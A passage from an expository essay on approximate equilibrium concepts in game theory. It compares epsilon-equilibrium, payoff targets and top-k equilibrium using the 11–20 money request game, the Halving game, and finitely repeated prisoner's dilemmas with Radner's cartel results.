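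On the other hand, if (D, L) paid Row exactly 1, then (U, L) would be an exact Nash equilibrium alongside (D, R). An analyst who does not know the payoffs to within a cent, and wants to miss no equilibrium of the true game, should therefore keep (U, L) as a candidate. Mailath and colleagues contrast this aim with finding an equilibrium that has another equilibrium close to it in every game with nearly the same payoffs, which requires a stricter concept than Nash equilibrium. Here (D, R) would meet the stricter standard, since a player who deviates unilaterally loses at least $499, but (U, L) would not.

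The earlier limit result still holds for this game. If the tolerance is half a cent, Row can play U with probability at most 1/2, because U earns Row at least a cent less than D whatever Column does. R then earns Column at least 250 on average, compared with 1 for L, so Column can play L with probability at most about 0.00002. Row can then play U with probability at most about 0.00001. At a tolerance of two cents, the ε-equilibria include (U, L), but at half a cent they are all extremely close to (D, R). Every finite game has a tolerance small enough to keep its ε-equilibria near its Nash equilibria, but no single tolerance is small enough for every game.

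### Almost at equilibrium or near one

The profile (U, L) is almost at equilibrium, because neither player can gain more than a cent by moving, but it is not near an equilibrium, because both players would have to change their actions completely to reach one. Etessami and Yannakakis (2010), in *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points*, emphasize this distinction and compare it to a physical system that has only a tiny net force on it but is far from where it would come to rest.

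*Nash Equilibrium for Sparse Games Part Deux* (2009), a blog post on computing equilibria, makes the same comparison with the roots of an equation. The function f(x) = x/1000 is only 0.01 at x = 10, but its root is at 0, ten units away. The comparison is close to literal in Nash's proof, where the Nash equilibria are the profiles that a rule for shifting probabilities leaves unchanged, and the ε-equilibria correspond to those the rule barely changes.

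In a finite game, if a profile is close to an equilibrium, no player can gain much by switching strategies. Take a two-player game with payoffs between 0 and 1, and let each player shift a total probability of at most δ away from their equilibrium strategy. A player's payoff falls by at most 2δ, because both players have moved, and the payoff of their best reply rises by at most δ, because only the other player's move affects it. Each player's regret, which was zero at the equilibrium, is therefore at most 3δ.

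The other direction depends on what may vary. In *"Almost" implies "near"*, Anderson (1986) proved that, for properties that can be stated in a certain formal language, an object that almost satisfies the property is near one that satisfies it exactly. Anderson's examples include the fixed points behind proofs like Nash's, and the limit argument above is a result of the same kind. Yet the economist Herbert Scarf, who devised a method for finding points that a function barely moves, had remarked that in general there is no constructive way to get from such a point to one near an actual fixed point.

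Etessami and Yannakakis explain why Anderson's theorem and Scarf's remark do not contradict each other. Anderson's theorem concerns one function at a time, so the tolerance can depend on the function. Scarf's remark concerns a method that must work for every function and can learn about each one only by calculating its value at chosen points. Games fall between these two cases. We know the whole payoff table, so we can in principle find a tolerance that works, but it may be extremely small.

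In the $500 game, the critical tolerance is visible in the table as a one-cent difference between two payoffs. Etessami and Yannakakis build games with ordinary payoffs in which it is far smaller. They start with a three-player game whose only Nash equilibrium has the first player using strategies 1 and 2 with tiny probabilities, and strategy 2 twice as often as strategy 1. They then add a fourth player, who bets on strategy 1 or strategy 2 and gets a payoff of 1 if the first player uses it and 0 otherwise. The bet does not affect anybody else's payoff. In the only Nash equilibrium of the larger game, the fourth player always bets on strategy 2. But betting on strategy 1 lowers the fourth player's chance of winning by less than a tiny number t, so if the fourth player always bets on strategy 1 while the others play as before, the profile is an ε-equilibrium with ε = t. This profile is as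 far from the Nash equilibrium as a profile can be, because the fourth player's probability of betting on strategy 2 is 0 instead of 1.

With three or more players, the equilibrium conditions multiply the players' probabilities together, so t can be produced by repeated squaring. Squaring 1/2 repeatedly gives 1/4, 1/16 and 1/256, and after ten squarings the result is 1/2¹⁰²⁴, a decimal with more than 300 zeros after the point. The size of the game grows only moderately with each squaring. Six squarings are enough to make t smaller than the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic.

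This could count against Nash equilibrium rather than against the tolerance. The fourth player has almost no chance of winning either way, and nobody would care which bet they placed. Yet Nash equilibrium predicts the bet with certainty, based on a difference too small for any real person to detect.

The problem is milder with two players. Etessami and Yannakakis prove that for any two-player game and any distance δ, there is a tolerance ε that keeps every ε-equilibrium within δ of a Nash equilibrium and takes only moderately many digits to write down. The proof starts from an ε-equilibrium and uses a linear program to minimise, under linear constraints, the slack z that the equilibrium conditions need at some profile close to it. The ε-equilibrium meets the constraints with z = √ε. The smallest z is a fraction whose length depends on the size of the game and of δ, so it is either zero or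 at least some known positive number. If √ε is below that number, the smallest z must be zero, so some profile close to the ε-equilibrium has zero slack and is a Nash equilibrium.

Researchers nevertheless usually mean ε-equilibrium when they speak of an approximate equilibrium. *On the Complexity of Approximating a Nash Equilibrium* argues that it is more natural to relax the conditions that define an equilibrium than to ask for a profile close to one. A survey by the computer scientist Costis Daskalakis, quoted in the 2009 blog post, adds that players can easily check whether their own actions are nearly optimal. Checking that a profile is near an equilibrium requires knowing something about where the equilibria are. Two-player games with whole-number or fractional payoffs always have an equilibrium whose probabilities are fractions, but in some three-player games every equilibrium involves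 irrational probabilities, so any list of fractions a computer prints has positive regret and is not an exact equilibrium.

Which notion is better depends on what we want to know. If regret is small, no player has much reason to deviate alone, but we cannot infer from this what players would do or earn in a Nash equilibrium.

### When the limit is not an equilibrium

The limit argument relies on payoffs changing gradually with the strategies. Suppose two firms sell the same product to 100 customers, each of whom buys one unit from the cheaper firm. If the prices are equal, the firms split the customers evenly. A unit costs the first firm $10 to make and the second firm $12. If the first firm charges $11.99 and the second charges $12, the first earns $199. It could get as close to $200 as it liked by raising its price towards $12, so its regret is $1. The second firm sells nothing, but it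 could win customers only by selling at a loss, so its regret is zero. If the first firm charges $11.999, its regret falls to ten cents, and it approaches zero as the price approaches $12. In the limit both firms charge $12, and the first firm earns only $100. Its regret jumps to $100 because it suddenly loses half its customers when the prices become equal.

Endless play can cause the same trouble even when each round has only a few actions. In one of Mailath and colleagues' examples, a single player decides in each period whether to stop or continue. The reward for stopping grows with time, and she discounts later rewards. If each period's delay reduces a reward's value by 10 percent, stopping in period t is worth 1 − 0.81ᵗ, valued at period 0. This is 0 at the start, about 0.88 in period 10 and about 0.99 in period 22. Waiting one more period is always better, so there is no best time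 to stop, but with a tolerance of 0.01 she can stop in period 22. With smaller tolerances she stops later, and in any given period she continues once the tolerance is small enough. Her strategies therefore converge to never stopping, which earns nothing. The same happens in Everett's penny game, where the guesser says heads less and less often as ε falls, and in the limit never says it.

In both games, the very distant future matters as much as the near future. Mailath and colleagues rule this out with a condition from Drew Fudenberg and David Levine, "continuity at infinity", which requires that two strategy profiles give nearly the same payoffs if they agree for long enough. Discounting and a fixed ceiling on the size of each period's reward together guarantee it. The stopping game fails the condition because its rewards grow too fast, and Everett's game fails it because it has no discounting.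 Under the condition, if a sequence of ε-equilibria converges while ε goes to 0, the limit is a Nash equilibrium. If the penny lost 1 percent of its value with each round, Everett's game would have an exact equilibrium, in which the guesser says heads with probability 1/11 in every round.

### Why a payoff target has no zero setting

Reducing the tolerance to zero leaves exactly the Nash equilibria, but raising a fixed payoff target need not. In the prisoner's dilemma, all four pure profiles meet a common target of −1. Only mutual cooperation and mutual defection meet a target above −1 and up to 0, only mutual cooperation meets one above 0 and up to 2, and no profile meets a higher one. No common target therefore selects only mutual defection, the game's only Nash equilibrium. Setting a different target for each player does not do so either, because mutual defection meets both targets only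 if neither is above 0, and mutual cooperation then meets them too.

This happens in general because whether a profile meets a target depends only on the payoffs at that profile. If a profile meets everybody's target, so does any profile that gives every player at least as high a payoff. Whether a profile is a Nash equilibrium also depends on what each player would get by switching. Generalized satisfaction equilibrium accepts unsatisfied players if they cannot become satisfied by switching, so even a very high target can exclude nothing. With a target above 3, nobody can ever be satisfied, so all four profiles qualify.

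A fixed target can still match Nash equilibrium by coincidence. In the stadium game from the first section, a target of 1 selects exactly the three pure Nash equilibria, because meeting gives each person the highest possible payoff.

To turn a target into Nash's condition in every game, we have to let it depend on the others' play:

Γᵢ(s₋ᵢ) = maxₜ uᵢ(t, s₋ᵢ).

Player i's target is now the best-reply payoff, which depends on the other players' strategies. In the prisoner's dilemma, Row's target is 3 when Column cooperates and 0 when Column defects, and only mutual defection meets both players' targets. Subtracting ε from each player's target gives ε-equilibrium. In a finite game with only pure strategies, a target slightly below the best-reply payoff would still give the same Nash equilibria, as long as it stayed above the next-best payoff. With mixed strategies, any lower target can admit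 strategies that are not best replies, because a player can mix a best reply with a worse one to reach any payoff in between.

A player with a moving target has to know what her best reply would earn, but there is a way to reach Nash equilibrium that requires somewhat less knowledge. Becker and Chakrabarti (2005), in *Satisficing behavior, Brouwer's Fixed Point Theorem and Nash Equilibrium*, prove that equilibria exist by using reply rules in which players move to a better reply, which need not be the best one. Nash's own rule from 1951 is similar. A profile stays unchanged under such a rule only when nobody has a better reply, which means that everyone is already playing a best reply. Players can therefore settle for less than the best at each step, and the profile at which they would stop moving is still an exact Nash equilibrium.

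## Where the notions give different answers

In a finite game, if the tolerance is small enough, the only pure profiles that pass are Nash equilibria. Some games have no pure Nash equilibrium, so an analyst who wants a pure prediction has to relax the standard until some profile passes. Which profile passes first can depend on whether the standard is a payoff target, a distance from the best payoff, or a rank among the available actions.

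### The 11–20 game

Arad and Rubinstein's *The 11–20 Money Request Game* (2012) studies a game of this kind. Two players each ask for a whole number of Israeli shekels from 11 to 20. Each receives the amount they asked for, and a player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other receives an extra 20 shekels.

The best reply to any request above 11 is to ask for one less. Against 20, for example, asking for 19 earns 39. Nobody can undercut a request for 11, so the best reply to 11 is 20. The game has no pure Nash equilibrium, because two players cannot each ask for one less than the other. If one asks for 11 and the other for 20, the first does better by switching to 19.

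The game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. Asking for 20 always earns 20, so every other request that the players use must also earn 20 on average. A request for 19 does so if it wins the bonus 5 percent of the time, a request for 18 if it wins 10 percent of the time, and so on. Each player therefore asks for 20 with probability 5 percent, 19 with 10 percent, 18 with 15 percent, 17 with 20 percent and 16 with 25 percent. The remaining 25 percent goes to 15, because lower requests would earn less than 20 on average.

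To find the pure ε-equilibria, we need each player's regret at every pair of requests. If the requests are equal, each player could gain 19 by asking for one less. If they differ by one, the lower player is already playing a best reply, and the higher player could gain 18 by asking for one less than the lower player. If they differ by two or more, the lower player could gain at least 21. The exceptions are 12 against 11 and (11, 11), because nobody can ask for less than 11. In both cases the best switch is to 20, which gains 8 for the player asking for 12 and 9 for either player at (11, 11).

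| Profile | Payoffs | Regrets | Ranks of the replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| (20, 20) | 20, 20 | 19, 19 | 2, 2 |
| (19, 20) | 39, 20 | 0, 18 | 1, 2 |
| (12, 11) | 12, 31 | 8, 0 | 9, 1 |
| (11, 11) | 11, 11 | 9, 9 | 10, 10 |

No pair of requests is a pure ε-equilibrium at a tolerance below 8. At 8, (12, 11) and (11, 12) qualify, and at 9, (11, 11) does too. No other pair qualifies until 18, which admits all the remaining pairs that differ by one. (20, 20) first qualifies at 19, which admits all 28 pairs that differ by at most one. Any tolerance that admits (20, 20) therefore also admits (11, 11), where each player gets 9 less.

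Ranking replies gives nearly the reverse result. Against any request above 11, the best reply is to undercut by one and the second best is to ask for 20. If both players accept either of their two best replies, the equilibria are (20, 20), (19, 20) and (20, 19). At (12, 11), the player who asks for 12 is using the second-worst of ten replies. Pradelski and Tarbush use the game as an example of one with top-k equilibria but no pure Nash equilibrium.

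A payoff target of 20 gives the same three profiles as the top-2 rule. A player reaches 20 only by asking for 20 or by winning the bonus, and only one player can win it, so at least one player must ask for 20. The players cannot both reach a higher target.

The ε-equilibrium (12, 11) depends on no request being able to undercut 11. Arad and Rubinstein also devised a version in which a player who asks for 20 against 11 wins the bonus too. This raises the regret of asking for 12 against 11 from 8 to 28. The smallest workable tolerance rises to 18, which allows eight pairs of adjacent requests, from 12 and 13 up to 19 and 20. The top-2 equilibria and the profiles that meet a target of 20 do not change.

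### A game where the notions agree

Pradelski and Tarbush's Halving game has a similar structure but no such conflict. Two players each request between 1 and 10 marbles and normally receive what they requested. But if one player requests half the other's number, rounded down, that player receives 11 marbles and the other receives none. If one player requests 1 and the other more than 5, the first receives 1 and the second only 4.

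Against 10, the best reply is 5, which earns 11, and the second-best is 10, which earns 10. At (10, 10), each player therefore has a regret of 1 and a reply of rank 2. Every other profile fails a tolerance of 1, because at least one player either receives at most 9 marbles when 11 are available, or faces a request of 1 and receives at most one marble when 5 are available. The notions also agree when we relax them further, since a tolerance of 2, the top three replies and a target of 9 all admit the four profiles in which each player requests 9 or 10. Pradelski and Tarbush's Double or Dozen game, which also has ten actions per player, has a regret of 1 at (10, 10) too.

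The next table gives the strictest setting of each standard that any pure profile meets, assuming that both players have the same setting.

| Standard | 11–20 game | Halving game |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest tolerance | 8: (12, 11), (11, 12) | 1: (10, 10) |
| Smallest k | 2: (20, 20), (19, 20), (20, 19) | 2: (10, 10) |
| Highest target | 20: (20, 20), (19, 20), (20, 19) | 10: (10, 10) |

The notions all agree in the Halving game because each step down the ranking of replies lowers the payoff by the same small amount. Against a request of 8, 9 or 10, the second-best reply earns one marble less than the best, the third-best two less and the fourth-best three less. In the 11–20 game, the second-best reply to 20 earns 19 shekels less than the best, whereas the ninth-best reply to 11 earns only 8 less.

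### Six tests

The two games differ in their payoffs. Changing a game in other ways shows more directly what each standard responds to.

| Question | Payoff target | ε-equilibrium | Top-k equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| What if a player gains a better action but does not use it? | No effect | Regret rises if the action beats the old best reply | The current reply drops one rank |
| What if we multiply one player's payoffs by ten? | Positive payoffs reach the target more easily | That player's regret is ten times larger | No effect |
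| What if the others change their play? | The cutoff stays put | The cutoff moves with the best-reply payoff | The cutoff moves with the ranking |
| What must a player know to check? | Her own payoff | Her payoff and the best-reply payoff | How many replies are better |
| Can the set of profiles be empty? | Yes | Yes for pure strategies, no for mixed ones in finite games | Yes |
| Can everyone do better or worse than at a Nash equilibrium? | Both, but nobody falls below the target | Both | Both |

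In the first question of the Halving game, suppose that at (10, 10) one player gains an eleventh action that would earn her 100 marbles against a request of 10. If she keeps requesting 10, her payoff remains 10, so she still meets a target of 10, but her regret rises from 1 to 90 and her rank falls from 2 to 3. If she instead gains five actions that would each earn 10.5, her regret stays at 1 but her rank falls to 7.

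For the second question, suppose that one player in the 11–20 game counts in tenths of a shekel, so all her payoffs are ten times larger. If the tolerance remains 8, the profile where she asks for 12 shekels against 11 is no longer an epsilon-equilibrium, because her regret is now 80. The profile where she asks for 11 against 12 still is, because she has no regret there and the other player's is still 8. She also always meets a target of 20, since she now gets at least 110, and the number of profiles that meet both players' targets rises from 3 to 19. Converting her tolerance or her target into tenths as well would undo the change, while rank needs no conversion.

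A different change of payoffs affects only whether players meet their targets. Suppose the organisers of the 11–20 game give each player 8 extra shekels whenever the other asks for 11 or 12. The extra money does not depend on the player's own request, so every reply to 11 or 12 earns 8 more, and no regret or rank changes. But (12, 11) now pays 20 and 39, so both players meet a target of 20. Money that a player receives whatever she does can help her meet a target, but it does not affect Nash equilibrium, ε-equilibrium or top-k equilibrium. Counting that money seems right for somebody who needs 20 shekels for a train ticket.

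The third question is about the other player's choices. A player who asks for 20 always receives 20, so she always meets a target of 20. But her regret is 19 if the other player asks for 20, 17 if the other asks for 18, and 0 if the other asks for 11. The other player's request changes only what she could have won, so she could not notice the difference from her own winnings.

A player needs only her own payoff to check whether she has met a target, but to check a tolerance she also needs an upper limit on what her best reply would earn. In the 11–20 game, nobody can earn more than 39, so a player who has received 31 knows that her regret is at most 8, even if she doesn't know what the other player asked for. To confirm that a reply is among her best two out of ten, she must check that eight others are no better. Pradelski and Tarbush show that players don't need to know anything about each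 other's preferences. If each player knows the others' actions and chooses one of her k best replies to them, the result is a top-k equilibrium. It passes what they call the announcement test, meaning that if all the players announced their actions, no player who is content with a top-k reply would want to reconsider.

As shown earlier, no pure profile in the 11–20 game qualifies with tolerances below 8, with targets above 20, or under the top-k rule with k = 1. With mixed strategies, the game does have an ε-equilibrium, as every finite game does.

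### Better or worse than Nash

Players who tolerate less than the best payoff may get more or less than they would in Nash equilibrium. Pradelski and Tarbush make this point about top-k equilibrium, and it also applies to the other notions. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium with a tolerance of 1, and it pays each player 2 instead of 0. In the $500 game from the previous section, a profile that pays each player $1 instead of $500 is an equilibrium with a tolerance of one cent. That profile is also a top-2 equilibrium, and it meets a target of $1.

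In the Halving game, both players do better at (10, 10) than in the symmetric mixed equilibrium. Their payoffs add up to 20 at (10, 10) and to less at every other profile. The mixed equilibrium puts some probability on other profiles, so the expected total is below 20, and each player's half is less than 10.

The notions differ in how low a player's payoff can be. If every player's target is at least their payoff in a given Nash equilibrium, a profile that meets the targets leaves nobody worse off than in that equilibrium. With a tolerance of ε, the minimum depends on what a player can guarantee herself. If one of her strategies guarantees a payoff of g whatever the others do, her best reply earns at least g, so she gets at least g − ε in an ε-equilibrium. In the 11–20 game, asking for 20 guarantees 20, so with a tolerance of 8 nobody can get less than 12, which is exactly what the player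 asking for 12 receives. In a two-player zero-sum game, both players can guarantee their equilibrium payoffs, so each player's payoff in an ε-equilibrium is within ε of the equilibrium payoff. A rule based on rank sets no such minimum, because a second-best reply can be arbitrarily worse than the best one.

### When one notion implies another

Whether meeting a target implies being within a tolerance, or the reverse, depends on how the target compares with the best-reply payoff Bᵢ. Bᵢ is the most that player i could earn against the others' strategies in the profile s.

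If the profile meets every target and each target is at least Bᵢ − ε, then

uᵢ(s) ≥ Γᵢ ≥ Bᵢ − ε

for every player i, so the profile is an ε-equilibrium. If the profile is an ε-equilibrium and each target is at most Bᵢ − ε, then

uᵢ(s) ≥ Bᵢ − ε ≥ Γᵢ,

so the profile meets every target. The two standards coincide at a profile where Γᵢ = Bᵢ − ε for every player.

The best available payoff, Bᵢ, changes from profile to profile. In the 11–20 game it ranges from 20, against a request for 11, to 39, against a request for 20. With a tolerance of 8, meeting a target of 31 or more would therefore imply an ε-equilibrium, but two players can't both get 31. Every ε-equilibrium meets a target of 12 or less. For targets between 12 and 31, neither standard implies the other, and at a target of 20 no profile in this game meets both.

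In the Halving game, the best reply earns 11 against every request except 1, so a target of 10 and a tolerance of 1 are the same requirement when nobody requests 1. Any profile in which somebody requests 1 fails both. More generally, a fixed target works like a tolerance whenever the best available payoff hardly varies.

A top-k equilibrium is an ε-equilibrium if every player's kth-best reply is within ε of the best. An ε-equilibrium is a top-k equilibrium if every player's (k + 1)th-best reply is more than ε below the best. A target matches rank k if it is above the payoff of the (k + 1)th-best reply and no higher than the payoff of the kth-best. In the 11–20 game, a target of 20 agrees with the top-2 rule because exactly two replies earn 20 or more against any request above 11.

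### Would a satisfied player stay?

The main objection to payoff targets in games is that a strategy profile can meet every player's target and still not be stable.

1. At some profiles that meet every target, a player has another reply that would earn her much more.
2. She knows about this reply.
3. A player who knows about a much better reply switches to it.
4. A profile that a player will leave is not stable, and an equilibrium has to be stable.
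5. Some profiles that meet every target are therefore not equilibria.

The first premise is plainly true. At (20, 20) in the 11–20 game, both players have reached a target of 20, and either could have had 39. The fourth premise depends partly on what we mean by "equilibrium", but few game theorists would give it up. The dispute is about the second and third premises.

Simon faced the same objection about the house seller who accepts $16,000 when she would rather have $25,000. He answered that offers arrive one at a time, which denies the second premise. In a game, the equivalent answer is that a player who has reached her target stops searching and so never finds the better reply. This is plausible in a complicated game. *Economic Rationality*, a set of university course notes on satisficing, distinguishes between options that are "given" in the abstract, because some procedure would eventually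 list them all, and options that are given in a way that matters in practice. The notes mention the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. A salesman who is satisfied with his route may have no realistic way of finding a much shorter one that exists.

Simon did not claim that a seller with both offers in front of her would take the lower one, and he presented each of his answers as fitting only certain situations. None of them fits a player who can see the whole payoff table. The 11–20 game is an extreme case, because Arad and Rubinstein chose its rules so that players could find the best reply to most requests without error. If a player knows that the other will ask for 20, we can't explain her own request for 20 by saying that she hasn't thought of 19.

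She may not know what the other player will ask for, though. Arad and Rubinstein point out that 20 is the largest amount a player can be certain of getting, so it suits somebody who wants to avoid risk or strategic thinking. Under Simon's cautious rule, a player with a target of 20 also asks for 20, because no other request is certain to reach the target. But asking for 19 gives up only one shekel for a chance of 20 more, so it pays more on average if the probability that the other player asks for 20 is above 5 percent. Uncertainty can explain why she first asks for 20, but it gives her no reason to keep doing so once she learns that the other player has asked for 20 and will do so again.

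Simon suggested that aspirations rise when good options are easy to find. A player who tries 19 against 20 and receives 39 may therefore no longer be satisfied with 20. If both players come to want more than 20, no profile can satisfy them both. The profile (20, 20) is thus stable only as long as neither player discovers what else is available. Simon allowed that adjustable aspirations might lead in the long run to optimal choice with search costs included. If they do, the players will settle where no reply is better by more than the cost of finding it, which is an ε-equilibrium with ε equal to the search cost. A payoff target would then describe players who are still learning about the game.

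Other defenders of satisficing reject the third premise and hold that a person can rationally decline the better option even when it is easy to get. *We Are Optimizers* discusses several of them, including Hubin and Bass, who question whether rational preferences must be transitive (if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer A to C). The essay argues that the usual defences are not clearly justified or turn out to recommend optimising after all. Sen's example of someone who takes the second-best option to avoid looking greedy has little force in the 11–20 game, because a player who undercuts the other takes nothing from them.

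If one player departs from (20, 20) by switching to 19, the payoffs become 39 and 20, and both players still meet their targets. The player still asking for 20 could then switch to 18 and earn 38, which would leave the other with 19, just below the target. In the prisoner's dilemma, the first departure from mutual cooperation already leaves the other player with −1.

Top-k equilibrium is open to the same objection, and equally so at (20, 20), because the top-2 rule does not limit how much better the best reply can be. The player may not have examined every option, but that defense again relies on the player's ignorance, and there are only ten numbers to check.

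The objection can also be raised against ε-equilibrium. A player whose regret is positive but below ε still has a better reply, and a player who prefers more money to less should take it. This works only if the third premise covers every gain, however small. The natural answer comes from the small wheat trader in Levine's *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?*, who does not bother to manipulate the market for a few cents. The trader may know that some profit is there, so this reply, unlike Simon's, does not depend on ignorance.

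It does depend on the gain being small compared with the trouble of getting it, which the definition of ε-equilibrium does not ensure. The player who asks for 12 against 11 could ask for 20 and receive two-thirds more with no more trouble. If she does, the player who asked for 11 loses the bonus and is left with 11 shekels, when asking for 19 would now earn 39. These two sensible moves lead from the ε-equilibrium (12, 11) to (20, 19), one of the three profiles that the targets and the top-2 rule selected. There, the player who asks for 20 could gain 18 by switching to 18. With a tolerance of 8, the player who asks for 12 at (12, 11) gives up less than either player at (20, 20), but the sum is still large enough to bother with.

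## Repeated games with a known last round

In a single prisoner's dilemma, a tolerance of 1 is large, because mutual cooperation gives each player only 2. If the players play 100 rounds, each can earn 200 by cooperating throughout, and a single gain of 1 is small by comparison. ε-equilibrium can therefore allow cooperation in a long game at a tolerance too small to allow it in one round. Whether it does depends on how the analyst measures the gain from defecting.

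### Backward induction

Suppose two players play the dilemma for T rounds, both know T, and each sees what the other did in every earlier round. A strategy now specifies an action for each round after every possible history of play. Nothing follows the last round, so each player gains 1 by defecting there, whatever happened before. Since both will defect in round T regardless, cooperating in round T − 1 cannot earn a reward in round T, so they defect in round T − 1 too. The same reasoning applies to round T − 2 and so on back to the first round.

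Game theorists call this backward induction. It finds the game's subgame perfect equilibria, which are strategy profiles that form a Nash equilibrium from every history onwards, including histories that would never occur if the players followed the profile. Here the only such equilibrium is for both players to defect in every round, whatever happened earlier.

The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* points out that constant defection is also the only Nash equilibrium outcome of this game. This needs a separate argument, because a Nash equilibrium may rest on a threat that a player would not carry out. If a pair of pure strategies leads to any cooperation, there is a last round in which somebody cooperates. A player who cooperates in that round could instead defect then and in every later round. She would gain 1 immediately and lose nothing later, since she would otherwise have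 received 0 in the later rounds and gets at least 0 by defecting, however the other player responds. Her total regret is therefore at least 1. A probabilistic version of the argument covers mixed strategies.

### One gain spread over many rounds

Any pure profile with some cooperation therefore has a total regret of at least 1, and this minimum is reached when both players use a trigger strategy. A player using this strategy cooperates until somebody defects, and then defects in every later round. If both players use it, each earns 2T. A player who instead defects in round t earns 2 in each of the t − 1 earlier rounds, 3 in round t and 0 in each later round, for a total of 2t + 1. Her best deviation is to defect only in the last round, which earns her 2T + 1, a gain of 1.

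Roy Radner avoided the backward induction result by measuring payoffs as averages over the whole game. Defecting in the last round gains a player 1, which averages to 1/T over T rounds, so for T = 100 cooperation throughout is a 0.01-equilibrium. This depends on the trigger, the threat to stop cooperating once the other player defects. Against someone who cooperates unconditionally, a player could gain 1 in every round by defecting, so her average regret from cooperating would be 1 however long the game lasted.

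In 1950, John Nash described a pair of trigger strategies for Flood and Dresher's hundred-round experiment and called them "very nearly at equilibrium" (quoted in Skyrms 2022, *The Social Contract, the Game of Life*). By defecting in the last round, one player could gain a penny and the other half a penny, which averages to 0.01 and 0.005 pennies per round over the 100 rounds.

With 100 rounds and a tolerance of 0.009, no pure ε-equilibrium contains any cooperation. At 0.01, the players can cooperate in all 100 rounds, or cooperate for the first 37 and defect afterwards. In the second case, the most that either player could gain is still 1, by defecting in round 37. Any tolerance that allows one round of cooperation also allows any number of rounds, so it does not help us predict how long cooperation will last.

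### How long a cartel can last

Radner applied the idea to an industry in *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives*. In each round, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. The firms would earn most by jointly restricting output, but each is tempted to produce more than its share. Radner assumed that firms are satisfied with nearly optimal replies and proved that, if the industry's lifetime is long compared with the number of firms, there are equilibria in which the cartel lasts for any given duration. If the number of firms is large compared with the lifetime, every equilibrium is close to the competitive one.

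An example shows why the ratio matters. Suppose that production costs nothing and that the market grows with the number of firms, so that the price in dollars is 100 minus the average output per firm. The best cartel has each firm produce 50 units, which sell at $50, and each firm earns $2,500 a round. If one of n firms expands its output while the others stay at 50, it can gain at most

625(n − 1)²/n dollars.

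This gain is $312.50 with two firms, about $5,060 with ten and about $61,000 with 100. It rises because a single firm can expand further in a bigger market before it pulls down the price. As in the dilemma, the best time to expand is the last round, because the other firms can't retaliate afterward. Averaged over 1,000 rounds, the gain is about 31 cents with two firms, $5 with ten and $61 with 100. So two firms can sustain the cartel to the end with a tolerance of a dollar, while 100 firms need many more rounds or a much larger tolerance.

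The other result follows because a firm can always expand in one round and then produce nothing. If the price in some round is p, any firm could earn at least np²/4 by expanding in that round. Firms earn at most $2,500 a round on average, so at least one firm would give up no more than $2,500T in profits by doing this. If the number of firms n is 10,000T, a price of just $2 in a single round would leave that firm with an average regret of at least $7,500. With any smaller tolerance, the price in every round must therefore stay within $2 of the competitive price, which is zero.

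### What the player sees in the last round

A player who reaches round 100 of the prisoner's dilemma gets 3 if she defects and 2 if she cooperates. Defecting gains her 1 in that round, although the gain is only 1/100 when averaged over all 100 rounds. Mailath and colleagues object to Radner's equilibria on this ground, and they distinguish two ways of measuring regret after a given history.

Their version of the game uses discounting in place of averages. A payoff received one round later is worth δ times as much, where δ is a number below 1. Let h be a history in which t rounds have already passed, and let πᵢ(s | h) be player i's payoff from then on if everybody follows the profile s, valued at the time of the decision. A profile is a contemporaneous perfect ε-equilibrium if

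πᵢ(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ | h) − πᵢ(s | h) ≤ ε

for every player i, every history h and every alternative strategy s′ᵢ. It is an ex ante perfect ε-equilibrium if

δᵗ [πᵢ(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ | h) − πᵢ(s | h)] ≤ ε.

The ex ante condition discounts the gain from deviating back to the start of the game, so it allows large mistakes if they happen late. Every contemporaneous perfect ε-equilibrium is also an ex ante one. The two conditions are identical without discounting or when ε = 0.

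With δ = 0.9, a gain of 1 in the 45th round is worth 0.9⁴⁴, or just under 0.01, at the start. Trigger strategies in a 45-round dilemma are therefore an ex ante perfect 0.01-equilibrium, but they are a contemporaneous perfect ε-equilibrium only if ε is at least 1. If ε is smaller and the players use pure strategies, both must defect in the last round after every history. Last-round play then doesn't depend on what happens in the round before, so defecting in that earlier round also gains 1. Backward induction proceeds as it does for exact equilibrium and leaves only constant defection, however long the game is.

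Mailath and colleagues state this result without restricting it to pure strategies, but it can fail when players randomise and ε is fairly large. Suppose there is no discounting and both players use trigger strategies, except that in the last round, if nobody has defected, each cooperates with probability 1/3. Each player's regret in that round is then 1/3. In the round before, defecting gains 1 but loses the 2/3 that the last round is worth on average, for a net gain of 1/3. The profile is therefore a contemporaneous perfect ε-equilibrium for ε = 1/3, and the players cooperate in every round but the last. The well-supported form of the condition restores the result for all ε below 1, because cooperating in the last round pays 1 less than defecting.

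A one-person example shows how much the ex ante condition permits. In each period a player can continue or end the game, and ending it costs her a dollar, so her best plan is never to end it. But if δ is 0.9, a plan to end the game in period 44 loses less than a cent when valued at the start, so it satisfies the condition with a tolerance of 0.01. When period 44 arrives, following the plan would cost her the full dollar.

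The right condition depends on where the tolerance comes from. If the analyst's payoffs may be slightly wrong, the argument from the section on ε-equilibrium applies to each history separately. Mailath and colleagues show that every subgame perfect equilibrium of a game with nearly the same payoffs is a contemporaneous perfect ε-equilibrium of the game as written, and that the converse holds for pure strategies. Cooperation in the last round of the dilemma would require the payoffs to be wrong by 0.5, as in a single game, however many rounds came before. The ex ante condition suits a player who chooses a plan at the start and will not reconsider it.

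Parilina, Pisareva and Zaccour (2026), in *Approximate perfect equilibria in finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with asymmetric players*, calculate the ex ante and contemporaneous tolerances for players who differ in patience or in their temptation to defect. Their strategies are milder than trigger strategies because, after a first defection, both players defect for a limited number of rounds and then return to cooperation. Only a second defection ends cooperation for good. In one of their examples, the game lasts 20 rounds, mutual cooperation pays 10, a lone defector gets 15, and the players' discount factors are 0.9 and 0.45. The ex ante tolerance has to be at least 0.9¹⁹ × 5, or about 0.68, while the contemporaneous tolerance has to be at least 5, the full gain from defecting once.

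The patient player determines the ex ante tolerance that cooperation requires, because discounting from the start reduces her last-round gain less. Patience therefore raises the required tolerance here, whereas in an endless game it makes cooperation easier to sustain because future punishment matters more.

### Take or pass

In a finite game with pure strategies, the two conditions are equivalent once ε is small enough, by the gap argument from the section on zero tolerance. Radner's cooperative equilibria are consistent with this because he let the number of rounds grow as ε fell. Mailath and colleagues give an example of a game with no last round in which the conditions differ at every positive ε.

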